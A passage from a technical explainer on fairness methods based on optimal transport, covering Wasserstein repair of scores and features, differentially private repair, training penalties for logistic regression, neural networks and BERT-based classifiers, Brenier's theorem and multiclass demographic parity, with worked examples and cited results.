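where $\hat\sigma$ is an estimate of the variability that the auditor computes from the two sorted samples. Suppose that each group has 1,000 people and that the two distributions have the same shape, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and averages 0.1 apart. The interval for the squared distance then runs from about 0.0065 to 0.0135, so the distance itself lies between 0.08 and 0.12.

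The approximation requires that the distributions differ, because if they are identical, $\sigma$ is zero and the normal limit no longer applies. The interval is therefore least reliable just after a successful total repair. The approximation also requires continuous quantile functions, which rules out scores with only a few distinct values.

Del Barrio and colleagues therefore test whether the distance is below a chosen margin $\Delta_0$, rather than whether it is zero. The null hypothesis is that the distance is at least $\Delta_0$, so anyone claiming that the groups are nearly equal must provide evidence for it. In simulations with normal distributions, a margin of 1 and a true distance of 0.9, the test confirmed near-equality in 17% of trials with 50 people per group, 74% with 1,000 and 94% with 2,000. Having less data makes this test harder to pass, unlike an ordinary test of equality,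 which becomes easier to pass.

The margin is a matter of judgement. For one model of US incomes, del Barrio and colleagues found that the disparate impact ratio reached 0.8 when the squared distance fell below 0.00225, but that distance will differ for other models and thresholds.

Other methods suit other audits. The software package Fairlearn uses the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the original one, to compute intervals for the gap in acceptance rates. *Sublinear Algorithms for Wasserstein and Total Variation Distances* (2025) approximates the distance between men's and women's scores by sorting the scores into buckets. *Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests approximate strong parity together with a minimum level of utility, which helps an auditor judge whether an apparent trade-off between parity and utility comes from the algorithm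 or from chance.

### Repair with private data

A fitted repair contains information about the people in the sample, and their race or health may be confidential. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from the result. If two datasets $S$ and $S'$ differ in a single person's record, a private algorithm $M$ must satisfy

$$P(M(S) \in O) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(M(S') \in O)$$

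for every set $O$ of possible results. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy.

In *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) divide the range of scores into $k$ bins and compute the share of the sample in each combination of group and bin. They add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $2/(n\varepsilon)$ to each share, where $n$ is the size of the sample. The noise can make a cumulative distribution decrease in places, so they replace it with a close one that never decreases. They then compute the barycenter and the transport plans from these noisy distributions alone, so the later steps reveal nothing more about anyone.

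In terms of people, the noise has a scale of $2/\varepsilon$ per bin, whatever the sample size. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 20 people, which hardly matters in a bin of 2,000 but swamps a bin of ten. Privacy therefore costs small groups the most. Apart from constants and logarithms, the error that Xian and colleagues derive for the cumulative distribution of group $a$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{N_a}} + \frac{\sqrt{k}}{N_a \varepsilon}.$$

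The first term comes from sampling and the second from privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they are equal for a group of 100, while for a group of 10,000 the privacy term is a tenth of the sampling term. Using fewer bins reduces both terms and brings the groups closer to parity, but makes the scores less accurate because everyone in a bin starts from the same rounded score.

### When the population changes

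All these guarantees concern future applicants from the same population as the sample. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study what happens when the share of good borrowers changes in some groups. They assume that good borrowers in each group still have the same features as before, and so do bad ones. If $\pi_a$ is the share of group $a$ who would repay, the acceptance rate is

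$$\pi_a \, \mathrm{TPR}_a + (1 - \pi_a) \, \mathrm{FPR}_a,$$

where $\mathrm{TPR}_a$ and $\mathrm{FPR}_a$ are the acceptance rates among good and bad borrowers. These two rates stay the same, so the overall rate must move with $\pi_a$.

In the loan example, the repaired scores give both groups an acceptance rate of 60% at a threshold of 0.5. In group B, the bank accepts 84% of good borrowers and 45% of bad ones. If a recession lowers the share of good borrowers in group B from 38% to 28%, the group's acceptance rate falls to 56%, breaking parity even though the bank has changed nothing. If the share falls by ten points in both groups, the two acceptance rates stay within 0.2 points of each other. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a fixed rule can satisfy parity both before and after such a shift only if it does not distinguish good borrowers from bad ones or if the changes in the groups offset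 each other. A rule with equal error rates across groups keeps them equal under this kind of shift.

If only the groups' sizes change, the repair preserves parity because it still maps every group to the same distribution, though that distribution is no longer the barycenter.

The bank can restore parity by refitting the repair on recent applications, without waiting to see who repays. Asiaee and Aryan also estimate the new shares of good borrowers from such unlabelled data and use them to correct the predicted probabilities, which matters for accuracy. The new sample must represent the people the bank will score. *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport* (2024) warns that a repair can otherwise amplify the imbalance in its data. An auditor who does not know how the population will change can follow *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) and consider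 the worst case among all populations within a given Wasserstein distance of the sample.

Frequent refitting increases sampling error because recent samples are smaller. With about 2,000 recent applicants from each group, the expected sampling gap is 3.9 points, as large as the gap the recession caused in the example.

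## Training a model with a Wasserstein penalty

A repair changes the scores of a finished model, and the usual rule requires each applicant's group to do so. A developer can instead add the Wasserstein distance between the groups' score distributions to the training loss as a penalty. This requires the sensitive attribute only during training. If the finished model may use the attribute, the penalty has little advantage in theory, because repairing the best prediction already achieves strong parity at the lowest possible squared error.

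### The penalty for logistic regression

Jiang and colleagues use logistic regression, which computes a score $s = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta^\top w})$ from a person's features $w$ and the model's parameters $\theta$. Ordinary training minimises the log loss $L(\theta)$. Their version minimises

$$\alpha L(\theta) + (1 - \alpha)\,\beta \sum_a W_1(\hat\mu_a, \hat\nu),$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the distribution of the scores in group $a$ of the sample, $\hat\nu$ is their $W_1$ barycenter, and the numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between accuracy and parity.

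Sorting gives the optimal plan. If the group has $N$ scores and the target has $M$, we copy each group score $M$ times and each target score $N$ times, then sort both lists and match them in order. The mass $T_{ij}$ moved from group score $s_i$ to target score $t_j$ is the number of matched copies divided by $NM$. With group scores of 0.3 and 0.6 and target scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, this gives the plan in the earlier example.

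A program can find every non-zero entry of the plan without making the copies, by walking once along the two sorted lists. The plan has at most $N + M - 1$ such entries, so with 1,000 scores and 1,000 targets, at most 1,999 of the million entries are non-zero. Apart from the sorting, the running time grows linearly with the number of scores, so the total running time is nearly linear.

The distance is $\sum_{ij} T_{ij} |s_i - t_j|$. The plan depends only on the order of the scores, and a small enough change in $\theta$ leaves that order alone unless there are ties. We can therefore hold $T$ fixed when differentiating:

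$$\frac{\partial W_1}{\partial s_i} = \sum_j T_{ij}\, \mathrm{sign}(s_i - t_j), \qquad \nabla_\theta W_1 = \sum_i s_i (1 - s_i)\, w_i \sum_j T_{ij}\, \mathrm{sign}(s_i - t_j).$$

Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it pulls each score towards its partners in the target. In the example, the derivative for the score of 0.3 is $-1/2$, because both of its partners, 0.4 and 0.5, lie above it. The score of 0.6 sends mass 1/3 up to 0.8 and mass 1/6 down to 0.5, so its derivative is $-1/6$ and the upward pull is weaker. The factor $s_i(1 - s_i)$ comes from the logistic function and is small for scores near 0 or 1, which makes them hard to move.

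Each member of group $a$ has mass $1/N_a$, and the objective adds the groups' distances without weighting them by group size. The penalty therefore affects each member of a small group more strongly than each member of a large one.

Jiang and colleagues start from an ordinary trained model, compute the barycenter once and take up to 80,000 gradient steps. They set $\alpha$ to 0 in the run whose score histograms they print, which gives the log loss no weight. The scores in that run stay informative only because the model was already trained and the target barycenter is fixed and spread out. Stopping the gradient steps early gives a partial repair.

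The pull of $W_1$ doesn't weaken as two partners approach each other, so it can close a gap completely. Suppose a rule may read the attribute, and two people of equal rank have scores $d$ apart. With squared error and a penalty of weight $\kappa$ on the $W_1$ distance between the two groups, leaving a gap of $g$ costs $p_1 p_2 (d - g)^2 + \kappa g$, which is smallest at

$$g = \max\left(d - \frac{\kappa}{2 p_1 p_2},\ 0\right).$$

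*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* derives this pattern, known as soft-thresholding, for an upper limit on $W_1$ instead of a penalty. In the loan example, a weight of 0.096 shortens every gap by 0.2, which brings three of the five ranks to parity and leaves the other two with a gap of 0.1 each. The $W_2^2$ penalty that Generali Lince and colleagues studied shrinks all gaps by the same proportion without closing any.

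### Neural networks and small batches

Risser, Vincenot and Loubes (2019), in *Tackling Algorithmic Bias in Neural-Network Classifiers using Wasserstein-2 Regularization*, add $\kappa W_2^2(\mu_0, \mu_1)$ to the loss of a neural network. If $c_i$ is the average score in the other group at the ranks that person $i$ occupies, the derivative with respect to that person's score is

$$\frac{2}{N_a}(s_i - c_i).$$

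Here the pull grows with the distance, so people far from their counterparts move most.

Neural networks usually learn from mini-batches, small random subsets of the data, and the distance between two small samples is on average too large. Averaging the optimal plans over many random batches gives a valid plan between the full distributions, and no valid plan can cost less than the true squared distance. The excess is worst when a batch contains one member of each group. The average penalty is then

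$$(m_0 - m_1)^2 + s_0^2 + s_1^2,$$

where $m_a$ and $s_a$ are the groups' means and standard deviations. For normal distributions the true value is $(m_0 - m_1)^2 + (s_0 - s_1)^2$, which is zero when the groups have the same mean and spread. The batch version is zero only when everyone gets the same score, so training on it pushes the scores towards a constant.

Having more members of each group in a batch reduces the bias. The table assumes that both groups' scores are uniform between 0 and 1, so the true distance is 0. With $n$ members of each group in a batch, the average squared distance is $1/(3(n+1))$.

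| Members of each group in the batch | Average squared distance | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.067 | 0.26 |
| 24 | 0.013 | 0.12 |
| 99 | 0.003 | 0.06 |

Real batches can contain this few members of a group. In one of the credit datasets that Medina-Olivares and colleagues used, 2% of the 150,000 applicants are 25 or younger, and they considered batch sizes from 32 to 256. About half of all batches of 32 contain no young applicant, and a batch of 256 contains five on average. The penalty in their reported results compares the age groups separately among defaulters and non-defaulters, and more than half of the batches of 256 contain no young defaulter. The penalty baseline in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) compares group averages and covers only the groups that appear in the batch, so it would omit a rare group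 from many training steps.

Risser and colleagues avoid most of the bias by estimating both groups' cumulative distributions before each batch from all the training data, or from a large random subsample. They then look up the counterpart $c_i$ of each person in the batch and compute derivatives for those people only. Their approximation of each derivative also divides by the number of group members with nearby scores. The exact derivative does not, so isolated scores move further than they should.

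The first experiment again involves predicting high incomes from US census data, here with 45,222 people. Without a penalty, the network was right 82% of the time and predicted high incomes for women at 0.37 times the rate for men. With the penalty, accuracy fell to 78% and the ratio rose to 0.68. That accuracy is only slightly better than predicting a low income for everyone, which would be right about 76% of the time because only 24% of the training cases have high incomes. The share of low-income women whom the network wrongly predicted to have high incomes rose from 5% to 20%.

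In the second experiment, the network had to separate handwritten digits of 5 and above from lower ones. Risser and colleagues turned about half the images upside down to form a second group, then introduced a known bias by relabelling 65% of the upside-down sevens in the training data as low digits. On correctly labelled test images, the penalty raised the ratio of positive predictions between the groups from 0.86 to 0.96. Accuracy rose from 92% to 93% for upside-down images and fell from 96% to 95% for upright ones. Parity helped the disadvantaged group here because the two groups contained the same mix of digits.

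The third used more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The network predicted whether annotators had labelled a person attractive, and the sensitive attribute was whether they had labelled the person young. The ratio rose to about 0.6 with little loss of accuracy, but exceeded 0.8 only with a large loss. In a variant that compares prediction errors instead of scores, the largest increases were for people with glasses and relatively dark tans. Glasses are 4.7 times as common among the people not labelled young, so the network compensated for age through visible features associated with it.

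### When smoothing is needed

Sorting works only on a line. If a model returns several numbers per person, such as the probabilities of ten occupations, finding the exact plan means solving a much larger optimisation problem. Entropic smoothing gives a faster approximation. It minimises

$$\sum_{ij} T_{ij} C_{ij} + \varepsilon \sum_{ij} T_{ij} \log T_{ij},$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the cost of moving mass from $i$ to $j$. The second term favours plans that spread mass over many destinations. The solution has the form $T_{ij} = u_i K_{ij} v_j$, with $K_{ij} = e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$, so it remains to find the factors $u_i$ and $v_j$. Sinkhorn's algorithm starts with every $v_j$ equal to 1 and alternates between two steps:

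$$u_i \leftarrow \frac{a_i}{\sum_j K_{ij} v_j}, \qquad v_j \leftarrow \frac{b_j}{\sum_i K_{ij} u_i}.$$

The first step makes each row of the plan sum to the available mass $a_i$, and the second makes each column sum to the required mass $b_j$. Each step slightly changes the sums set by the other, but these errors shrink as the steps are repeated. Every operation is differentiable, so gradients can pass through them to train a neural network.

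In the earlier example, 0.3 and 0.5 move to 0.4 and 0.8, with half the mass on each point, and the exact $W_1$ distance is 0.2. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the smoothed plan sends only 73% of the mass in order and moves it an average distance of 0.227. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it sends more than 99.99% in order, and the average distance is almost exactly 0.2. But a smaller $\varepsilon$ takes more iterations, and the exponentials can become too small for a computer to represent.

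The choice of smoothing parameter doesn't always matter much. *RECAST* (2026), a method for reconstructing a classifier from limited data, lowered it from 0.2 to 0.005 on census data. The predicted labels stayed largely the same, and the average margin between the distances that determine them fell only from 82.66 to 81.08.

Medina-Olivares and colleagues point out that a penalty on single scores needs no smoothing. Jiang and colleagues used smoothing only to compute the barycenter, on a grid of 50 to 90 bins. Sorting would have been enough there too, because a weighted median of the groups' cumulative distribution functions gives the $W_1$ barycenter directly.

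### Text and language models

*Fair Text Classification with Wasserstein Independence* (Leteno, Gourru and colleagues, 2023) applies the penalty inside the network instead of to its scores. A language model, BERT, turns each text into a list of numbers. One small network uses these numbers to predict the label, such as a person's occupation, and another uses them to predict the sensitive attribute, such as gender. The second network is trained first and then stays fixed.

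Let $z_y$ and $z_a$ be the internal representations of the two networks. The penalty is

$$W_1\big(p(z_y, z_a),\ p(z_y)\,p(z_a)\big),$$

the distance between the joint distribution of the representations and the distribution they would have if they were independent. To sample from the latter, the program pairs the $z_y$ of one text with the $z_a$ of another. Because the representations have many dimensions, a third network, the critic, estimates the distance.

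The main classifier can therefore learn from texts that have no attribute labels. On a collection of short biographies, the attribute network reached 99% accuracy with gender labels for only 1% of the training texts. It reached 98.1% when trained instead on 8,640 synthetic sentences from another dataset.

Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025) analyze the method theoretically in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*. If the penalty used final decisions and true attributes, it would equal a weighted sum of the groups' departures from demographic parity. The guarantee is weaker when a network predicts the attribute. For yes-or-no decisions and two equally large groups, their bound allows an extra gap in acceptance rates of four times the network's error rate. On a dataset of tweets labeled as African American or Standard American English, the network was wrong 11.5% of the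 time, so the bound would allow a gap of 46 percentage points even with no measured dependence.

The experimental results were better than this bound suggests. The fairness score in the table is 100 minus the typical gap, in percentage points, between the groups' rates of correct predictions within each class. It does not measure demographic parity. The last column shows how often a separate classifier could recover the attribute from the representations.

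| Data and training | Accuracy | Fairness score | Attribute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, no penalty | 72.3% | 61.2 | 87.9% |
| Tweets, penalty | 75.2% | 91.4 | 86.9% |
| Biographies with BERT, no penalty | 82.3% | 85.1 | 98.0% |
| Biographies with BERT, penalty | 82.4% | 89.0 | 96.5% |
| Biographies with a Mistral-based model, no penalty | 85.5% | 86.1 | 97.9% |
| Biographies with a Mistral-based model, penalty | 85.2% | 90.0 | 97.8% |

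The penalty changed the predictions but did not make the representations independent of the attribute, so anyone who reuses the representations for another purpose can still recover gender. Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 100 for BERT on the biographies reduced gender recovery to 77.7%, but also lowered accuracy to 81.2%.

For language models that generate text, *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes on sets of prompts that differ only in a demographic term. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, not a Wasserstein distance. It averages the divergence of each prompt's next-word distribution from the mean distribution of the set. All the distributions cover the same vocabulary, so they avoid the problem of samples with no values in common. But the divergence does not account for meaning. Moving probability from "doctor" to "physician" counts as much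 as moving the same amount from "doctor" to "thief", if the probabilities are otherwise alike. A Wasserstein distance could count the first move as smaller if it used a distance between words that reflected their meaning.

### Where training fails

The log loss of logistic regression is convex, so gradient descent with suitable steps approaches its lowest value. Adding the penalty makes the objective non-convex. Suppose a group's only feature is equally often $-1$ and $1$, and the target scores are 0.3 and 0.7. One value of $\theta$ gives these scores, and $-\theta$ gives them too, with the two halves of the group swapped. The penalty is zero at both values but 0.2 halfway between them, where everyone scores 0.5. It is therefore not convex, because a convex function cannot rise between two minima. Because the penalty ignores who gets which score, training can also reverse the order of people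 within a group, which a repair by rank never does.

The results can be erratic with neural networks. On the celebrity photographs, Risser and colleagues found that penalty weights above 0.005 sometimes gave the same result as a lower weight, sometimes a fair but inaccurate classifier, and sometimes one that was both unfair and inaccurate.

A network can also satisfy the penalty by giving everyone the same score. This seems to have happened when Medina-Olivares and colleagues trained a network on 233,154 vehicle loans with a penalty weight of 0.1. Its AUC fell from 0.638 to 0.500, which is no better than chance. Its squared error was 0.170, the same as if every applicant had been given the overall default rate of 21.7%. The small-batch bias may have contributed, since it favours constant scores. Their own model combines logistic regression with a neural network, and on the dataset with 2%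 young applicants, the same weight lowered its AUC only from 0.850 to 0.849.

A good weight for one problem is therefore a poor guide to the next. Risser and colleagues used about 0.00002 for digits and about 0.004 for photographs. Developers usually retrain the model at many weights to find a good one, whereas changing the strength of a geometric repair requires no retraining. As a shortcut, Risser and colleagues suggest setting the weight from the relative size of the two gradients, then lowering it after each pass through the data if accuracy is too low, or raising it if parity is too low.

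Selecting a model automatically can also go wrong. On the tweets, with a weight of 0.1, Leteno and colleagues' criterion for balancing accuracy and fairness selected a model with a fairness score of 99.5 and an accuracy of 50.4%. The network had barely begun to learn, and it scored high on fairness because a classifier that guesses treats both groups alike.

Low disparity on the training data does not ensure low disparity for new applicants. Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on the difference, but with two groups, a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, it requires about 112,000 people from each group. The bound also applies to a model chosen independently of the data, whereas training uses the same data to choose the model. Replacing the penalty with an explicit limit on the distance leaves the same problem, so *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* distinguishes meeting the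 limit on calibration data from fairness on held-out data. A bank that is allowed to use the attribute at decision time can still repair a penalised model's scores by rank, using a fresh sample. Chzhen and colleagues' bound on the remaining gap then applies.

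## Repairing features and several-class outputs

The repairs and penalties described so far act on a model's scores. In this field, optimal transport was first applied to the model's input features.

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* starts with an audit of an employer that selects applicants with a secret algorithm. The auditor sees only the features the algorithm reads and tries to predict the sensitive attribute from them. If nobody can do better than chance, no algorithm that reads only those features can accept the groups at different rates.

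Suppose some rule accepts a fraction $\beta$ of the disadvantaged group and fails the four-fifths rule, so that it accepts more than $1.25\beta$ of the favoured group. Someone who sees only the decisions can guess that accepted people belong to the favoured group and refused people to the other. The average of the error rates in the two groups is then below

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\beta + 1 - 1.25\beta\big) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{\beta}{8}.$$

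If the best guess of the attribute from the features has a higher average error rate than this limit, no decision rule with that $\beta$ can fail the four-fifths rule. For $\beta = 0.4$ the limit is 0.45. For a selective employer, $\beta$ is small and the limit is close to 1/2, so data pass the test only if they reveal almost nothing about the attribute.

For data that do not pass, the paper matches ranks across groups in each feature separately and does not change the recorded outcomes. An employer can then train any model on the repaired features. The groups need not be defined by the sensitive attribute. The paper's example is a Texas law that admits the top tenth of every high-school class to the state university. The law ranks students within their school, and the school a student attends correlates with race.

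The loss in usefulness from repair varied greatly between datasets. The paper measures a model's usefulness as 1 minus the average of its error rates on the two outcomes, so guessing gives 50%. On US census data, a total repair for sex lowered this figure from about 74% to 72%. On 1,000 German credit records, with borrowers split at age 25, it fell from about 72% to 50%, so predicting who was a good borrower from the repaired features was no better than guessing. Repairing the census data for all four combinations of sex and race lowered usefulness about as much as repairing for sex alone or race alone, whichever lowered it more.

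### Two features that give the group away

The proof that rank matching hides the group covers one feature. With several, the group can still show in how the features vary together.

Suppose a bank uses income and savings, both measured in standard deviations from the average. In each of two equally large groups, the two features are jointly normal and each follows a standard normal distribution, but their correlation is 0.8 in group 0 and −0.8 in group 1. Repairing the features one at a time changes nothing, since each has the same distribution in both groups. Yet guessing group 0 whenever income and savings lie on the same side of the average is right 80% of the time. If the bank accepts everyone whose two values sum to more than 1, it accepts 30% of group 0 and 6% of group 1, because high incomes usually come with high savings in group 0 and with low savings in group 1.

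In 2018, del Barrio and colleagues proposed total repair, which moves each person's features together. Each person is now a point $x$ with $d$ coordinates, moves are measured by the squared straight-line distance, and the target is again the $W_2$ barycenter. In the example, the sum of the two features varies three times as much as their difference in group 0, and a third as much in group 1. The repair multiplies the sum by 2/3 and the difference by 2 in group 0, and swaps these factors in group 1. Afterwards, the features are uncorrelated in both groups, the bank accepts 21% of each group, and no function of the two repaired features can reveal the group.

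The repair no longer keeps people in order on each feature. For example, suppose one member of group 0 has an income of 1 and savings of 1, and another has an income of 0.8 and savings of 0. The repair moves the first to (0.67, 0.67) and the second to (1.07, −0.53), so the second person now has the higher income.

### Brenier's theorem

Points in a plane have no natural ranking, so something else has to take the place of matching by rank. Brenier's theorem, named after the mathematician Yann Brenier, supplies it. Suppose that the starting distribution gives no mass to sets of dimension $d-1$ or lower, which in a plane means points and curves. Then exactly one plan has the lowest mean squared distance, and it is a map of the form

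$$T(x) = \nabla \varphi(x),$$

where $\varphi$ is a convex function. Del Barrio and colleagues point out that Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán had published a similar result in 1989.

In a plane, one can picture $\varphi$ as the surface of a bowl. The map sends each person to the point whose coordinates are the slopes of the bowl where that person stands. On a line, the slope of a convex function never decreases, so the map keeps everyone in order and the theorem reduces to matching by rank. For group 0 in the example, the bowl is

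$$\varphi(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{6}(x_1 + x_2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

What survives of order in higher dimensions is a property called cyclical monotonicity: no set of people could lower their total squared distance by exchanging destinations among themselves. For two people at $x$ and $x'$ it means that

$$(x - x') \cdot (T(x) - T(x')) \ge 0.$$

For the two applicants above, the product is $0.2 \times (-0.4) + 1 \times 1.2 = 1.12$. The reversal in income is allowed because the larger gap, in savings, keeps its direction.

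With two groups, the barycenter can be computed directly from the optimal map $T$ from group 0 to group 1. The repair moves a member of group 0 from $x$ to $p_0 x + p_1 T(x)$, just as the score repair averages a person's score with their counterpart's.

### Why people have to be split

With samples of $n_0$ and $n_1$ people, at points $x_i$ and $y_j$, finding the best plan is a linear programme, a problem in which both the cost and the constraints are linear in the unknowns:

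$$\min_{\gamma \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \|x_i - y_j\|^2 \, \gamma_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j \gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_0}, \quad \sum_i \gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_1}.$$

If the groups are equally large, an optimal plan exists that pairs people one to one, and both members of a pair move to their midpoint. If the groups differ in size, some people have several partners. Giving each person the average of the repaired points they share with their partners is a shortcut that does not achieve exact parity.

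The small example shows why, even in one dimension. Group 0 has scores of 0.3 and 0.6, and group 1 has scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, so the groups' shares are 2/5 and 3/5. The person at 0.3 has partners at 0.4 and 0.5. Weighting each pair by the shares gives that person two repaired points, 0.36 and 0.42.

| Method | Group 0 after repair | Group 1 after repair | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average point per person | 0.38, 0.66 | 0.36, 0.48, 0.72 | 0% and 33% |
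| Split mass | 0.36, 0.42, 0.54, 0.72 | 0.36, 0.42, 0.54, 0.72 | 33% and 33% |

In the second row, the four points carry weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 in both groups. Del Barrio and colleagues therefore replace each person with several weighted copies, one for each partner. This works well for a training set, but a bank deciding on one applicant must draw one of the copies at random. Tied scores also require a random draw.

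### What joint repair costs

Let $\eta_a(x)$ be the probability that a member of group $a$ with features $x$ will repay. Del Barrio and colleagues assume that this probability is Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. They state that the lowest error rate achievable with the repaired features exceeds the lowest one achievable with the original features and the attribute by at most

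$$2\sqrt{2}\, K \sqrt{p_0 p_1}\; W_2(\mu_0, \mu_1),$$

where $\mu_a$ is now the distribution of the features in group $a$.

The proof applies the best rule for the original features to the repaired ones. A decision changes only if the probability of repaying crosses 1/2 when the person's features move. The change then adds at most twice the difference between the two probabilities to the chance of an error, and so at most $2K$ times the distance moved. Averaging over everyone gives a bound of $2K\sqrt{p_0 p_1}\,W_2$, so the factor $\sqrt{2}$ in the published bound is unnecessary. In the income and savings example, if one standard deviation changes the probability of repaying by at most 0.1, the published bound is 18 more wrong decisions per 100 applicants and the sharper one is 13.

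However, the argument holds only if $\eta_0$ and $\eta_1$ are the same function, an assumption missing from the theorem. Suppose two equally large groups have identical features, and everyone in group 0 repays while nobody in group 1 does. Both functions are constant, the repair changes nobody's features, and the bound is zero. But a model given only the repaired features is wrong half the time, while one also given the attribute is never wrong. So the bound covers the information lost by moving the features, but not the information lost by hiding the group.

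Predictions from jointly repaired features are independent of the group, so a repair of the best score always does at least as well on squared error. In return, the data owner gets parity for every model that anyone later trains on the repaired features, whatever it predicts.

Del Barrio and colleagues' census experiment also compared three total repairs on 2,500 test cases. The five numerical features were age, education level, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. The ratio is the disparate impact ratio between women and men.

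| Repair of the test data | Logistic regression: error | Ratio | Random forest: error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 0.50 | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| Each feature separately | 21.3% | 0.94 | 21.5% | 1.09 |
| Joint, one average point | 21.8% | 0.94 | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| Joint, split mass | 20.8% | 1 | 20.5% | 1 |

Joint repair with split mass had the lowest error of the three repairs and exact parity, which is guaranteed because both groups end up with the same weighted points. The 95% confidence intervals for the other two repairs also include a ratio of 1, so the experiment does not prove that either would leave a gap in the wider population. Repairing each feature separately did much better here than the example with opposite correlations would suggest, presumably because most of the difference between men and women lay in the individual features. The random forest lost most of its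 lead over logistic regression under every repair because it had learned finer patterns from the unrepaired data, and moving the test cases disrupts those first.

### Three or more classes

A model that sorts people into $k$ classes, such as occupations, returns a probability for each class. These $k$ numbers add up to 1, so a score is a point in a simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. A decision for class $i$ is the corner $e_i$, where class $i$ has probability 1.

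In their 2022 paper on classification, Xian and colleagues use this picture to find the lowest possible error rate under demographic parity. Choosing class $i$ for a person with probabilities $s$ is wrong with probability $1 - s_i$. The sum of the absolute differences between $s$ and the corner is

$$\|s - e_i\|_1 = (1 - s_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} s_j = 2(1 - s_i),$$

so the chance of an error is half the distance to the chosen corner. Making decisions is thus a way of transporting people to corners. If a fraction $q_i$ of group $a$ must go to class $i$, the lowest error rate in the group is half the cost of the cheapest plan. Parity demands the same fractions in every group, which leaves only $q$ to choose:

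$$\text{lowest error rate} = \min_q \sum_a \frac{p_a}{2} W_1(\mu_a, q).$$

Here $\mu_a$ is the distribution of the true class probabilities in group $a$, and $q$ ranges over distributions on the corners. This is a $W_1$ barycenter problem with the barycenter restricted to corners. With two classes, $q$ is a common acceptance rate. In the loan example the formula gives a rate of 60%, at which 31.6% of decisions are wrong.

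With more classes, the solution can be surprising. Suppose a careers service recommends engineering, nursing or teaching to two groups of equal size, each split evenly between two types of people.

| Type | Probabilities (engineering, nursing, teaching) | Best class | Class under parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, first half | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Engineering | Engineering |
| Group A, second half | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | Engineering | Nursing |
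| Group B, first half | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | Nursing | Nursing |
| Group B, second half | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | Teaching | Engineering |

The error rate rises from 37.5% to 50%, the lowest possible under parity. Nobody is assigned to teaching any more, and half of group A is assigned to nursing, which suits only one in ten of them. Moving group B's strong nursing candidates to another class would add so many errors that the rule instead assigns the same number of people from group A to nursing. Minimizing the number of errors does not require every class to stay in use, and it treats all errors as equally bad.

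For each group, the optimal rule adds a fixed bonus to the probability of each class and picks the class with the highest total. In the example, bonuses of 0.5 for nursing in group A and 0.2 for engineering in group B give the last column of the table. With two classes, this is equivalent to using a separate cut-off for each group.

Parity can increase errors even when each class has the same share in both groups. Suppose a third of each of two equally large groups would repay. In one group the model identifies these people with certainty, and in the other it gives everyone a probability of 1/3. Without a constraint, the bank accepts a third of the first group and nobody from the second, and 16.7% of its decisions are wrong. Under parity the best common acceptance rate is a third, so the bank has to pick a third of the second group at random, and 22.2% of its decisions are wrong. The increase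 occurs because the model's predictions are more accurate for one group than for the other.

### From the formula to an algorithm

Xian and colleagues turn the theorem into a repair of a trained model, using a sample with scores and groups but no outcomes:

1. A linear programme finds the class shares and the transport plans for all groups at once. It can allow the shares to differ between groups by up to a chosen tolerance $\alpha$.
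2. The plans cover only the people in the sample, so for each group the algorithm works out bonuses that reproduce the plan there, apart from a few people on the boundaries between classes.
3. The model applies the bonuses to new people.

Tied scores again need a little random noise, which raises the error rate by no more than its average size.

The tests used logistic regression on data about census incomes, crime rates in American communities, and 393,423 online biographies with 28 occupations. BERT first converted the biographies into numbers. Disparity was the largest difference between any two groups in the share assigned to any class. Compared with FairProjection, an earlier method for several groups and classes, the algorithm reached lower disparity and kept more accuracy at a given disparity, most clearly on the biographies. It controlled disparity almost exactly where data were plentiful.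 It was less exact on harder problems, such as the one with five racial groups and five income brackets, which Xian and colleagues suspect is mainly due to a shortage of data for the smaller groups.

This measure is lenient when there are many classes. With 28 occupations, the average share is 3.6%, so a gap of one percentage point can mean that the classifier assigns a given occupation to 1% of women and 2% of men. The ratio is then 0.5, far below the four-fifths threshold.

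The running time grows quickly with the number of classes. On one processor core, the repair took 2.6 seconds for 116,515 people with two groups and two income classes, but 109 seconds for as many people with five groups and five classes. The biographies took 13 minutes. FairProjection took 33, 38 and 99 seconds on the same three problems, using a graphics processor.

### More dimensions, more computation and more data

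In more than one dimension, optimal transport has no quantile-function formula, and the linear programme for two groups of 10,000 people has 100 million unknowns. Sinkhorn smoothing makes problems of this size manageable.

Computing the barycenter becomes harder as the number of groups grows. A single transport plan gives the barycenter of two groups, but for $m$ groups of $n$ people, the standard exact formulation has one unknown for every way of picking one person from each group. Five groups of 100 people therefore lead to 10 billion unknowns. Jason Altschuler and Enric Boix-Adserà proved in 2021 that, unless P equals NP, no algorithm can compute barycenters, even approximately, in time polynomial in both the dimension and the size of the data.

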